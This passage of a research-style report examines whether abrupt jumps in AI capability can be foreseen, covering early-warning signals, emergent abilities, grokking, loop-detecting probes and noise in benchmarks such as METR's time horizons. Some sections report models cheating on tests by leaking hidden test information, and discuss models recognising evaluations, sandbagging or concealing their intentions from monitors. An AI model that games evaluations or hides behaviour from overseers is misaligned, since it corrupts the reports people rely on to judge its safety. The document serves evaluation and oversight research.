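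Clements and Ozgul (2016) note in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* that, in non-biological systems, the strength of the warning depends partly on how fast the transition happens. This is to be expected, since a system that moves quickly past its tipping point spends little time in the region where recovery is slow, and few readings fall there. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the usual warning signals but never have an abrupt transition.

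If some changes give no warning, an alarm and its absence are both weaker evidence. Suppose the prior probability of a change is 5%, and an alarm sounds before 60% of the changes it can detect and in 5% of all other periods. If it can detect every kind of change, an alarm raises the probability to 39%, and silence lowers it to 2.2%. If half of all changes are of a kind it cannot detect, those figures become 25% and 3.6%.

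Critical slowing down probably does not apply to AI capabilities. The theory describes systems that keep returning to a stable state, but the frontier time horizon keeps growing, and new models do not fall back towards the level of old ones. Researchers could study deviations from the trend line instead, but no theory predicts that these become more variable or more correlated before the trend breaks. A discovery that suddenly makes training much more efficient would be more like a fast external push than a slow approach to a tipping point. So more scatter in benchmark results is not by itself a reason to think an abrupt change is more likely.

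### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In AI, the question of advance notice first arose in comparisons of small and large models. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities of language models were "emergent". *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes these as abilities, such as multi-step arithmetic, that seem absent in smaller models and suddenly appear in larger ones. If that is how abilities arise, testing a small model gives little warning of what a slightly larger one will do.

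Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps came from the choice of metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that exact-match accuracy can change abruptly while the model's probability of giving the right answer improves smoothly. Suppose that an answer consists of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), that the model must get all ten right, and that errors are independent. If successively larger models get each token right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, they get the whole answer right 0.6%, 2.8%, 11% and 35% of the time. The ability seems to appear suddenly on a chart of whole-answer accuracy, but someone who had tracked accuracy per token could have anticipated it.

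A sudden jump in a score sometimes has a gradual cause that a better metric would have revealed. The jump can still be important, because an all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters in practice. For example, a computer program with one wrong token may not run at all.

The choice of metric explains some reported cases of abrupt change, but Barez and colleagues cite later work that found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text.) They also describe a theory that if a model learns many separate skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its overall loss can still fall smoothly. Smooth improvement in overall performance is therefore poor evidence that no individual ability is about to jump.

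Kendiukhov offers a partial resolution to the dispute. Research suggests that a model's loss in pre-training, the main stage of its training, predicts its abilities better than its size does. On this view, performance on a difficult task stays at chance until the loss has fallen far enough. Because overall loss follows regular trends as models get bigger, developers can estimate when it will reach a given level. But to predict when an ability will appear, they also need to know which level brings it, and usually nobody knows this until a model has reached that level.

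Repeated experience can make up for this. Kendiukhov reports that Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied 34 language models and that, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, all those with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. The advantage they got from earlier text rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of information) to about 0.4. At the same time, they formed induction heads, internal components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The overall loss curve had only a small bump.

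The induction heads formed during the jump, so they gave little notice of it. But a researcher who had seen the change in 33 models could have predicted it in the 34th from the base rate alone. Barez and colleagues add that in a 2025 comparison of training runs with different random starting points, abilities usually emerged at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially.

Similar changes may occur in much smaller models. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on a small collection of Shakespeare, one character at a time. They tracked measures such as average word length and the number of correctly spelled words, and reported a distinct point at which random fragments gave way to coherent words. The standard loss curves did not show this transition. They suggest that such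 transitions are a general feature of language model training, but one tiny model is limited evidence for that. Their measures also detect the transition only as it happens, so they give no advance notice.

### Progress measures inside the network

The best laboratory case of a hidden build-up is grokking, or delayed generalisation. Researchers train a small network on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network soon gets its training examples right, but its performance on new ones stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply.

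Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed the trained networks and found that they had learned to add by using trigonometric identities. The researchers used this finding to define progress measures, which are numbers calculated from a network's internals that track how far a mechanism has developed. They applied these measures to copies of the network saved earlier in training. As Barez and colleagues recount, the mechanism had been growing gradually throughout the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Performance improved suddenly once the mechanism was complete and the network lost its memorised answers.

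So there was notice for much of the plateau, but nobody could have used it the first time. The researchers needed the finished mechanism to know what to measure, and by then the jump had already happened. A progress measure could give warning for a second network learning the same task, but for an ability that no earlier network has acquired, there is no finished mechanism to study.

Understanding the mechanism can also produce testable predictions. One explanation of grokking is that a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. Researchers used this explanation to predict two new effects, "ungrokking" and "semi-grokking", and then confirmed both. This is stronger evidence than a pattern found afterwards, because the predictions could have failed.

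Language models offer a few similar cases. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, internal structures that track grammar appeared before a model improved on a grammar test, and suppressing those structures delayed the improvement, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge was on a plateau. But Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all evidence of this kind is retrospective. Researchers find a precursor after training and then trace it back through saved copies of the model. The local learning coefficient, which measures the geometry of the loss around a network's current parameters, changes at points that match known stages of training, but no one has yet used it to predict a transition.

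Researchers who look back through enough internal measures will probably find one that rose shortly before the jump by coincidence, as with the 20 indicators in the earlier example. Interventions like the one in the grammar study help rule this out, and so does naming the measure before the next training run.

### Predicting an ability by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues (2024) found a way to predict some abilities before they appear. They used fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of a particular task. A model that performs at chance on the task may start to do it after fine-tuning, so fine-tuned models show the ability at a lower level of general capability than ordinary models. They measured how that level changed with the number of examples. The fitted relationship, which they call an emergence law, estimates where the ability will appear in models without fine-tuning. According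 to Barez and colleagues, the law could predict, from small models alone, whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

If a developer's training compute grew fourfold each year, that would be about a year's notice. Unlike a progress measure, the method doesn't require a finished mechanism. But a forecaster has to choose the ability in advance and have examples of it to train on, so the method cannot warn of an ability nobody thought to test.

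More generally, Barez and colleagues are cautious about extrapolating scores on individual tasks from small models. Trends in small models predict the overall loss of larger ones well, but abrupt transitions make this extrapolation unreliable for particular abilities. Forecasters have had more success with narrower targets, such as whether a large model will memorise a particular passage. Developers can estimate this from smaller models or from the early part of the large model's training. If they miss a passage, they may train a full model that leaks it, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. The researchers who posed the problem therefore argued for catching as many cases as possible.

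Rare harmful behaviour is another such target. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which researchers sent a model a small number of queries and recorded the highest probabilities of a harmful response, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. These values grew predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could extrapolate to up to a thousand times as many. A risk indicator that counts incidents can therefore rise steeply after a release simply because many more people are using the model, even if the model has not changed.

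A 2026 study used measurements from training to predict reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its users want. Its predictions reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.82, which means that a randomly chosen case with reward hacking had an 82% chance of being rated as higher risk than one without it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1. AUROC doesn't measure how early a warning comes.

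### Detection versus early warning

A monitor can have a nearly perfect AUROC and still raise an alarm only after the failure has begun. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues showed this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (November 2026) with a simple failure, in which a language model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. This failure has a clear onset, the first token of the first loop.

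De Negri and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Another language model marked where each loop began, and people checked every response in the test sets that had reached the length limit. The monitors were linear probes, simple formulas that calculate a score from a model's internal activations at each token. The researchers used separate validation data to set each probe's alarm threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses would trigger it. They did not change the threshold afterward, because adjusting it after seeing the results can make a monitor's warnings look early.

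These are the results for the simplest probes, on prompts from the same sources as the training data:

| Model | Looping responses that triggered an alarm | Of these, first alarm before the loop | Same figure for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before onset |
| Llama | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before onset |
| Mistral | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after onset |

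On Apertus and Llama, the probes gave advance notice of loops, though only by about a hundred words. On Mistral, the probe caught almost every loop but usually after it had started, yet its AUROC was 0.99, about the same as on the other two models. De Negri and colleagues also tested a rule that only flags the last token of any response that reaches the length limit. This rule can never give advance warning, but its AUROC was above 0.998 on all three models.

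AUROC was a poor guide to early warning even when comparing probes on the same model. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by AUROC on the validation data and by the share of the last 256 tokens before the loop that they flagged on the test data. The two rankings agreed only weakly (Kendall's τ = 0.33). Ranking the probes by the share they flagged on the validation data predicted the test ranking much better (τ = 0.94).

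Early warning was also less reliable on prompts from sources that the probes had not seen in training. The simplest probes for Llama and Mistral still flagged almost every loop, but the share of first alarms that came before the loop fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. Part of the apparent notice may come from response length. Loops on Apertus and Llama typically begin after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe can do well partly by detecting that a response is already long.

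Even a warning signal with real predictive value can be wrong more often than right. The Apertus test set contained 116 loops among roughly 3,650 responses, a base rate of about 3%. The simplest probe raised an alarm before about 76 of the loops, but it also raised false alarms on about 200 healthy responses. An alarm on text that was not yet looping was therefore followed by a loop only about 28% of the time. The probe could still be a useful monitor, because stopping and restarting a response takes little compute, but one alarm would be a bad basis for confidently predicting a loop.

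### What carries over to frontier models

These experiments make it likely that at least some abrupt changes in AI have early signs. The mechanisms behind an ability can develop before performance improves, and fine-tuning can reveal the ability early. But the experimenters had advantages that people following frontier models lack. They knew which change they were looking for, could repeat it, and could inspect the network at any stage. A company training a frontier model can save copies and examine them, but it is unlikely to train the same model dozens of times. Outsiders usually see only the finished model's scores.

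The networks also differ greatly. Grokking experiments use small datasets, many passes over the same data and different training settings, and Barez and colleagues note that no one has shown that their quantitative results carry over to the training of large language models. The emergence law has been tested over a fourfold increase in computing power, so using it to forecast several generations of models ahead would be guesswork. A forecast that names an ability and a nearby scale is more credible than a general claim that small models show a jump is coming.

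Most AI news that people treat as an early warning is closer to detection of a change that has already happened. When METR measures a long time horizon, the model already has that ability. The measurement can still be an early warning of something else, such as faster AI research or more serious misuse, but however accurate it is, that claim needs separate evidence that the ability tends to come first. Testing a claimed early warning requires the date of the alarm, the date the later change began, and a threshold fixed before either.

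## Noise in AI evaluations

A benchmark score can jump even when models have not improved. Suppose a company's new model scores 65% on a test where its predecessor scored 47%. The new model may be better, but the questions may also have happened to suit it, the company may have run it with better software, or somebody may have corrected the answer key between the two tests. The earlier formula for how much to believe a report combined all such errors into one number, the artefact rate. This section describes where these errors come from and how large they are.

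### Sampling error

The questions in a test are a sample of all the questions that its makers could have written. If a model would solve a share p of that larger pool, and the test has n independent questions, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 now has 43 very hard mathematics problems. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is 7.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 65%. If two models take tests of this size with different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times larger, or 10.8 points. Their scores must then differ by 1.96 standard errors, about 21 points or nine problems, to be significantly different at the usual 95% level.

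| Questions | Standard error at 50% | Difference needed between two independent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 7.6 points | 21 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 14 points |
| 228 | 3.3 points | 9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4 points |

Even then, about one comparison in twenty between equally good models will cross the threshold by chance. The formula is also unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that solves all 43 problems, even though a model that could solve only 93% of the larger pool would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

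Running each task several times removes only some of the noise in a score. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always solves about a third, never solves another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed ones half the time, two-thirds of the variance in its score comes from which tasks are in the test, which repetition can't reduce. With 43 such tasks, even unlimited reruns would lower the standard error only from 7.6 to 6.2 points.

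Similar questions make the error larger, because a model that solves one will probably solve the others. If the questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). METR's suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of between one and 20 related tasks. In a simplified case of 76 families of three with a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be √2, and the 228 tasks would give the same standard error as 114 unrelated ones. METR allows for this by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, as described in its post on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

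Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error in the difference between their scores, because a hard set of questions lowers both. The difference then depends only on the questions that one model solves and the other misses. For example, if an old model solves 20 of 43 problems and a new one solves 28, the difference is 18.6 points. If they took different tests, that difference would be below the 95% threshold for significance. If they took the same test, and the new model solved nine problems the old one missed and missed one the old one solved, the standard error of the difference would be 6.8 points instead of 10.5, and the result would be well above the threshold. If each of those ten disagreements were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

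In January 2026, METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute, and compared the two. *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at 94 minutes (interval 49 to 171) under Vivaria and 78 minutes (39 to 150) under Inspect, on the same tasks. The intervals mostly overlap, but a paired test on the task scores found that o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. Overlapping intervals therefore don't rule out a difference, at least when the tasks are the same.

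### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon as a measure of AI capability in human terms. To calculate it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (4 hours if the times are 2 hours and 8 hours). If nobody has attempted a task, or nobody has succeeded, a researcher usually estimates its length.

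The times used to measure a task's length are rough. According to METR's post on modelling, 80% of individual attempts take within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four.

Next, METR runs the AI model on every task, usually six or eight times, and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a logistic curve, which relates the probability of success to the human time t:

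P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the time horizon at 50% success. The slope β measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The time horizon at 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The curve of success rate against task length can be very flat. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a slope (β) of about 0.58, so doubling a task's length lowers the odds of success by only a third. If the model's success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes rose from 50% to 60%, with the same slope, its 50% time horizon would double. A ten-point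 change is well within sampling error with only a few dozen tasks of that length.

METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with repetition, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It fits a new curve to each draw and publishes the range that covers the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons. For Opus 4.5, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A METR (2026) post on the method's limitations gives the view of one of the original paper's main authors, who had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

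The bootstrap accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for errors in the human times, a badly chosen curve, or a programming mistake.

### Near the longest tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that a model solves and tasks that it fails. The Decoder reported with the Mythos result that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. None takes more than 30 hours. When a model starts to solve the longest tasks, almost none remain to show where it begins to fail. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to roughly 8 or 20.

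METR's post on modelling, together with Becker's figure, shows how far the estimate for this one model moves under different analyses:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon at 50% |
|---|---|
| First estimate, February 2026 | about 14.5 hours |
| After the correction of March 2026 | 12 hours |
| As corrected, but counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| As corrected, private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
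| As corrected, adjusted for noise in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise in human times | 5.3 hours |

The March correction removed a penalty on steep slopes that METR's fitting program had mistakenly included. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the 50% time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent models' values by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. So the mistake had exaggerated growth as well as the latest score, and a bug that inflates the best models' results most could be mistaken for acceleration.

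The third row is stranger, because a better performance produces a lower score. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses the 50% success rate at a longer task length. If the model had solved all the easy tasks, its time horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12.

Opus 4.6's shorter time horizon on private tasks could mean that answers to the public ones had leaked. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total, changes most models' time horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of the difference came from four tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, where Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that a handful of tasks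 can have this much influence. If so, most of Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2, which had a time horizon of about 6 hours, could be due to which tasks happened to be in the suite, even if no answers leaked.

Errors in human task times also push up the highest estimates, because the longest tasks on a noisy list are disproportionately those whose length somebody overestimated. METR added more noise to the times, measured how the results changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggests that accounting for the noise would lower the standard estimate for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR warns against relying on those numbers. All the values in the table lie within the published interval, so none of them would have misled a reader who took the interval seriously.

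In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take eight hours or more. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

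The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts, as METR (2026) reported:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon at 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | far beyond the reliable range |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts in which the model used a shortcut left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut.

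METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A tester who took every pass at face value could have published a figure above 270 hours, which would have looked like the most abrupt change in the chart's history.

### What critics say about the tasks and the human times

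The objections above concern precision. METR's critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work or that the human times are sound.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people, and rarely penalize a single mistake. METR had rated the original tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder, and no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. He also calculates that the original suite had only about three successful human attempts per task. METR recruited the participants mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin sees as a reason to work slowly, though they also earned bonuses for finishing quickly.

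*How to game the METR plot* criticizes the benchmark for having only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, which decided the rankings in 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the problems but rejects the premise that the time a person needs for a task measures how difficult it is for an AI.

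METR acknowledges much of this in its post on limitations. Time horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train heavily on such tasks, so METR would have to build more realistic ones than the companies do to avoid overestimating real performance. An author of the original paper, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, explained that METR had deliberately made about as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars, because good tasks are costly.

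METR argues that the long-run trend holds despite these faults. Its longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as its shortest. If all the human completion times were twice as long as they should be, every time horizon would double, but the rate of growth would stay the same. When METR simulated random errors in these times, the trend also changed little.

That is a good reason for trusting the slope over several years, but not for trusting a single new reading. If the human times are twice too long for only the longest tasks, the latest models gain a spurious doubling that older models never got, and the chart appears to speed up. In its post, METR credits this worry to a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who noted that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. In the January suite, METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A sudden change would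 therefore appear in the part of the chart with the weakest data.

The gap that Naam found between METR's chart and company data also appears at 50% success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests that they succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours at most. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that METR's November update puts the same measure at about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models. OpenAI's estimated success rates also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. But the estimated rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so the gap is better evidence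 about the level of AI capability than about whether it is rising.

METR has also begun to test models on tasks that depend on judgement, which its critics said were missing. In one task in the November update, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

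### Errors in the test and its set-up

Errors in a test's answer key lower scores, most visibly for the best models. Lee notes that around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a once-popular test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise.

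Correcting a benchmark's answer key can make scores jump suddenly. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. The best score on that tier was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. These scores come from different tests, but errors alone can't explain the gap. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best model of 2025 had solved them all without getting credit, its true score would have been only about 47%.

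The evidence for SWE-bench Verified is less reassuring. In this benchmark, models try to fix 500 real software problems, and tests check their solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise their scores even as the faulty tests lower them. Since the faulty tests affect about 16% of the problems, a model that scores well above 84% may have remembered what those tests required. The audit could not show how often tests accept wrong solutions, because OpenAI selected problems that models tended to fail. Epoch AI also reviewed the benchmark in September and rated it "Flawed".

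METR found faults in its own suite too. In January 2026 it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, in many cases because a description was confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring contained errors. It also added 73 tasks. On the new suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a GPT-4 version from 2023 fell by 57%. Neither model had changed. Most of the difference came from the tasks and from random variation between runs, and the new software contributed little. (The change of suite also shortened the estimated doubling time, which the next section takes up.)

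Software can affect scores far more on other tests. A harness, or scaffold, is the program that gives a model tools and controls what it can see of its earlier work. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day the model came out in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

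The 37-point difference between those results is larger than the gap between GPT-6 Astra's standard score and the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July. Both of Astra's scores are correct. The higher one is a better guide to what a customer with OpenAI's tools can do, but only the standard score can be compared with scores for other companies' models. Plotting the 99.9% after the 30.2% would make the jump look more than twice as large as it does with the standard score.

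### Noise that hides risk

A score can also stay flat while capability or danger increases. One cause is weak elicitation, meaning testers don't get the model to perform as well as it can. They may choose an unsuitable harness, word the instructions badly, or stop the model before it has finished. METR tries to prevent this by adjusting its set-up on a few practice tasks before the main test and checking afterwards whether the model had enough compute.

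Weak elicitation can cause a false alarm later. If testers find a better harness six months after a model's release, the model's score jumps even though it could have done the tasks all along. For misuse risk, the important date is when the ability became available to users, which is earlier than the jump in the chart.

Results can also be noisy because a model recognises that it is being tested. It may then behave better than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do worse to appear less capable. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The same review caught it cheating many times. This check works only while models write down what they are really doing. METR welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, because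 such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed what METR called "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment. METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in a risk indicator could therefore mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding dangerous behaviour, and evaluators can't tell which from a standard pre-release test.

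Suppose a safety test is as accurate as the alarm in the example of the thousand quarters. It catches 80% of dangerous models, and a clean result lowers a 5% probability of danger to 1.2%. If half of the models it would have caught recognise the test and behave well, it catches only 40%, and a clean result lowers the probability only to 3.4%.

Testers may also be unable to publish everything they find. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

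### Cheap checks

The easiest check is whether the previous record lies inside the new result's interval. It did for Opus 4.6, whose lower limit of 5 hours was below GPT-5.2's 6 hours. The size of that jump is therefore very uncertain. Since both models took the same test, though, the overlap doesn't show that they are equal. It is almost as easy to check that both scores come from the same version of the test and the same harness. On ARC-AGI-3, comparing only scores that match in this way would remove more than half of the apparent jump from Opus 5 to Astra.

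If the tester publishes results for each question, readers can see where a gain came from. METR used a short table to trace Opus 4.6's unusual dependence on public tasks to four problems. A gain spread over many unrelated task families is unlikely to come from luck or leaked questions, though a change of harness could still produce one.

The next check should therefore be a different test, with other questions and preferably another tester. Marcus used this check on Mythos when he pointed to its ordinary position on the ECI. The check can miss a real but narrow improvement, since a model can get much better at long software tasks without moving much on a broad index. Agreement between the two tests is therefore stronger evidence than disagreement.

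Someone should also read the successful attempts, especially on the hardest questions. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating in its runs, and several people then review the flagged runs. This takes more work than the other checks, but it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon from more than 270 hours to 11.

Repeating a measurement averages out luck in the individual runs. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that careful verification showed the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to be random noise, but confirmed gains of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and about 1.5% for Opus 4.8. Repetition does little to correct for a leaked question or a faulty answer key, because the same error recurs in every run.

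New private questions avoid the problem of leaked questions, but they are expensive. Lee estimates that paying a programmer to complete a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, if it could find one willing. Outsiders also can't run new questions on unreleased models. The models behind the acceleration in METR's November study of Anthropic are unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so readers have to rely on whatever checks METR could make.

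## How often AI indicators break from trend, and how often the reports are revised

The examples so far have used an invented base rate of 5% for abrupt changes and invented rates for artefacts. Past records can replace these with rough estimates of how often indicators really break from trend and how often a striking reported change later turns out to be smaller or not real.

### Jumps in older technologies

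AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until 2020, looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies to get a baseline for AI. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend the new level arrived. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 is 100 years of progress in five years, or a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" above ten years and "large" above 100. It also judged subjectively whether each was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

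| In 38 trends | Substantial | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 14 large and robust discontinuities, all from ten events that each clearly contributed more to some metric than another century on the old trend would have. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were discontinuities of this kind.

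These figures are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain jumps, and it describes its result as a loose upper bound. The counts also depend on which curve the researchers extended. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven substantial jumps when compared with a linear or exponential trend, but none when compared with a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

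Two of the case studies were about AI, and neither contained a substantial discontinuity. One covered the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other covered AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and is often credited with starting the deep learning boom. This is weak evidence that AI progresses smoothly, because the ten-year jump needed to count as substantial is almost impossible in an indicator that moves fast. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a factor of about 145,000. A hundredfold jump overnight would therefore not qualify.

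Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities, and read up briefly on each. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust discontinuities, leaving 4 in 50 (8%). Sempere thinks the test rejects some real cases, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of printing.

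AI Impacts' 32% and Sempere's figure of about 8% measure different things. In a reply to Sempere's post, AI Impacts explained that 32% is the share of promising candidates that survived a detailed investigation, while Sempere had estimated how many technologies become promising candidates. AI Impacts had also assessed eight of his 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of those eight as big, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of the seven. If the same proportion of his 12 big cases are discontinuities, they make up about 10% of all 50 technologies, close to his own guess. This estimate is rough because it relies on only seven cases.

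The two methods also measure different things. Sempere's *Added techprior database* (2020) lists aviation as a big discontinuity because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them". AI Impacts looked at airspeed records from 1903 onwards and found just one substantial jump, of 19 years, in 1956. Those records begin with the Wright brothers' first flight, so they can't show the invention of the airplane as a jump.

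One commenter on Sempere's post thought the distinction nearly useless, because with enough hindsight and enough variables almost anything looks continuous. The commenter preferred to ask whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to react to it. European shipbuilding may have improved gradually, but the change was still abrupt for the Aztecs. This matters for AI because companies can watch a capability grow in unreleased models for months, while everyone else sees it arrive in a single day.

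### Counting records on the ECI

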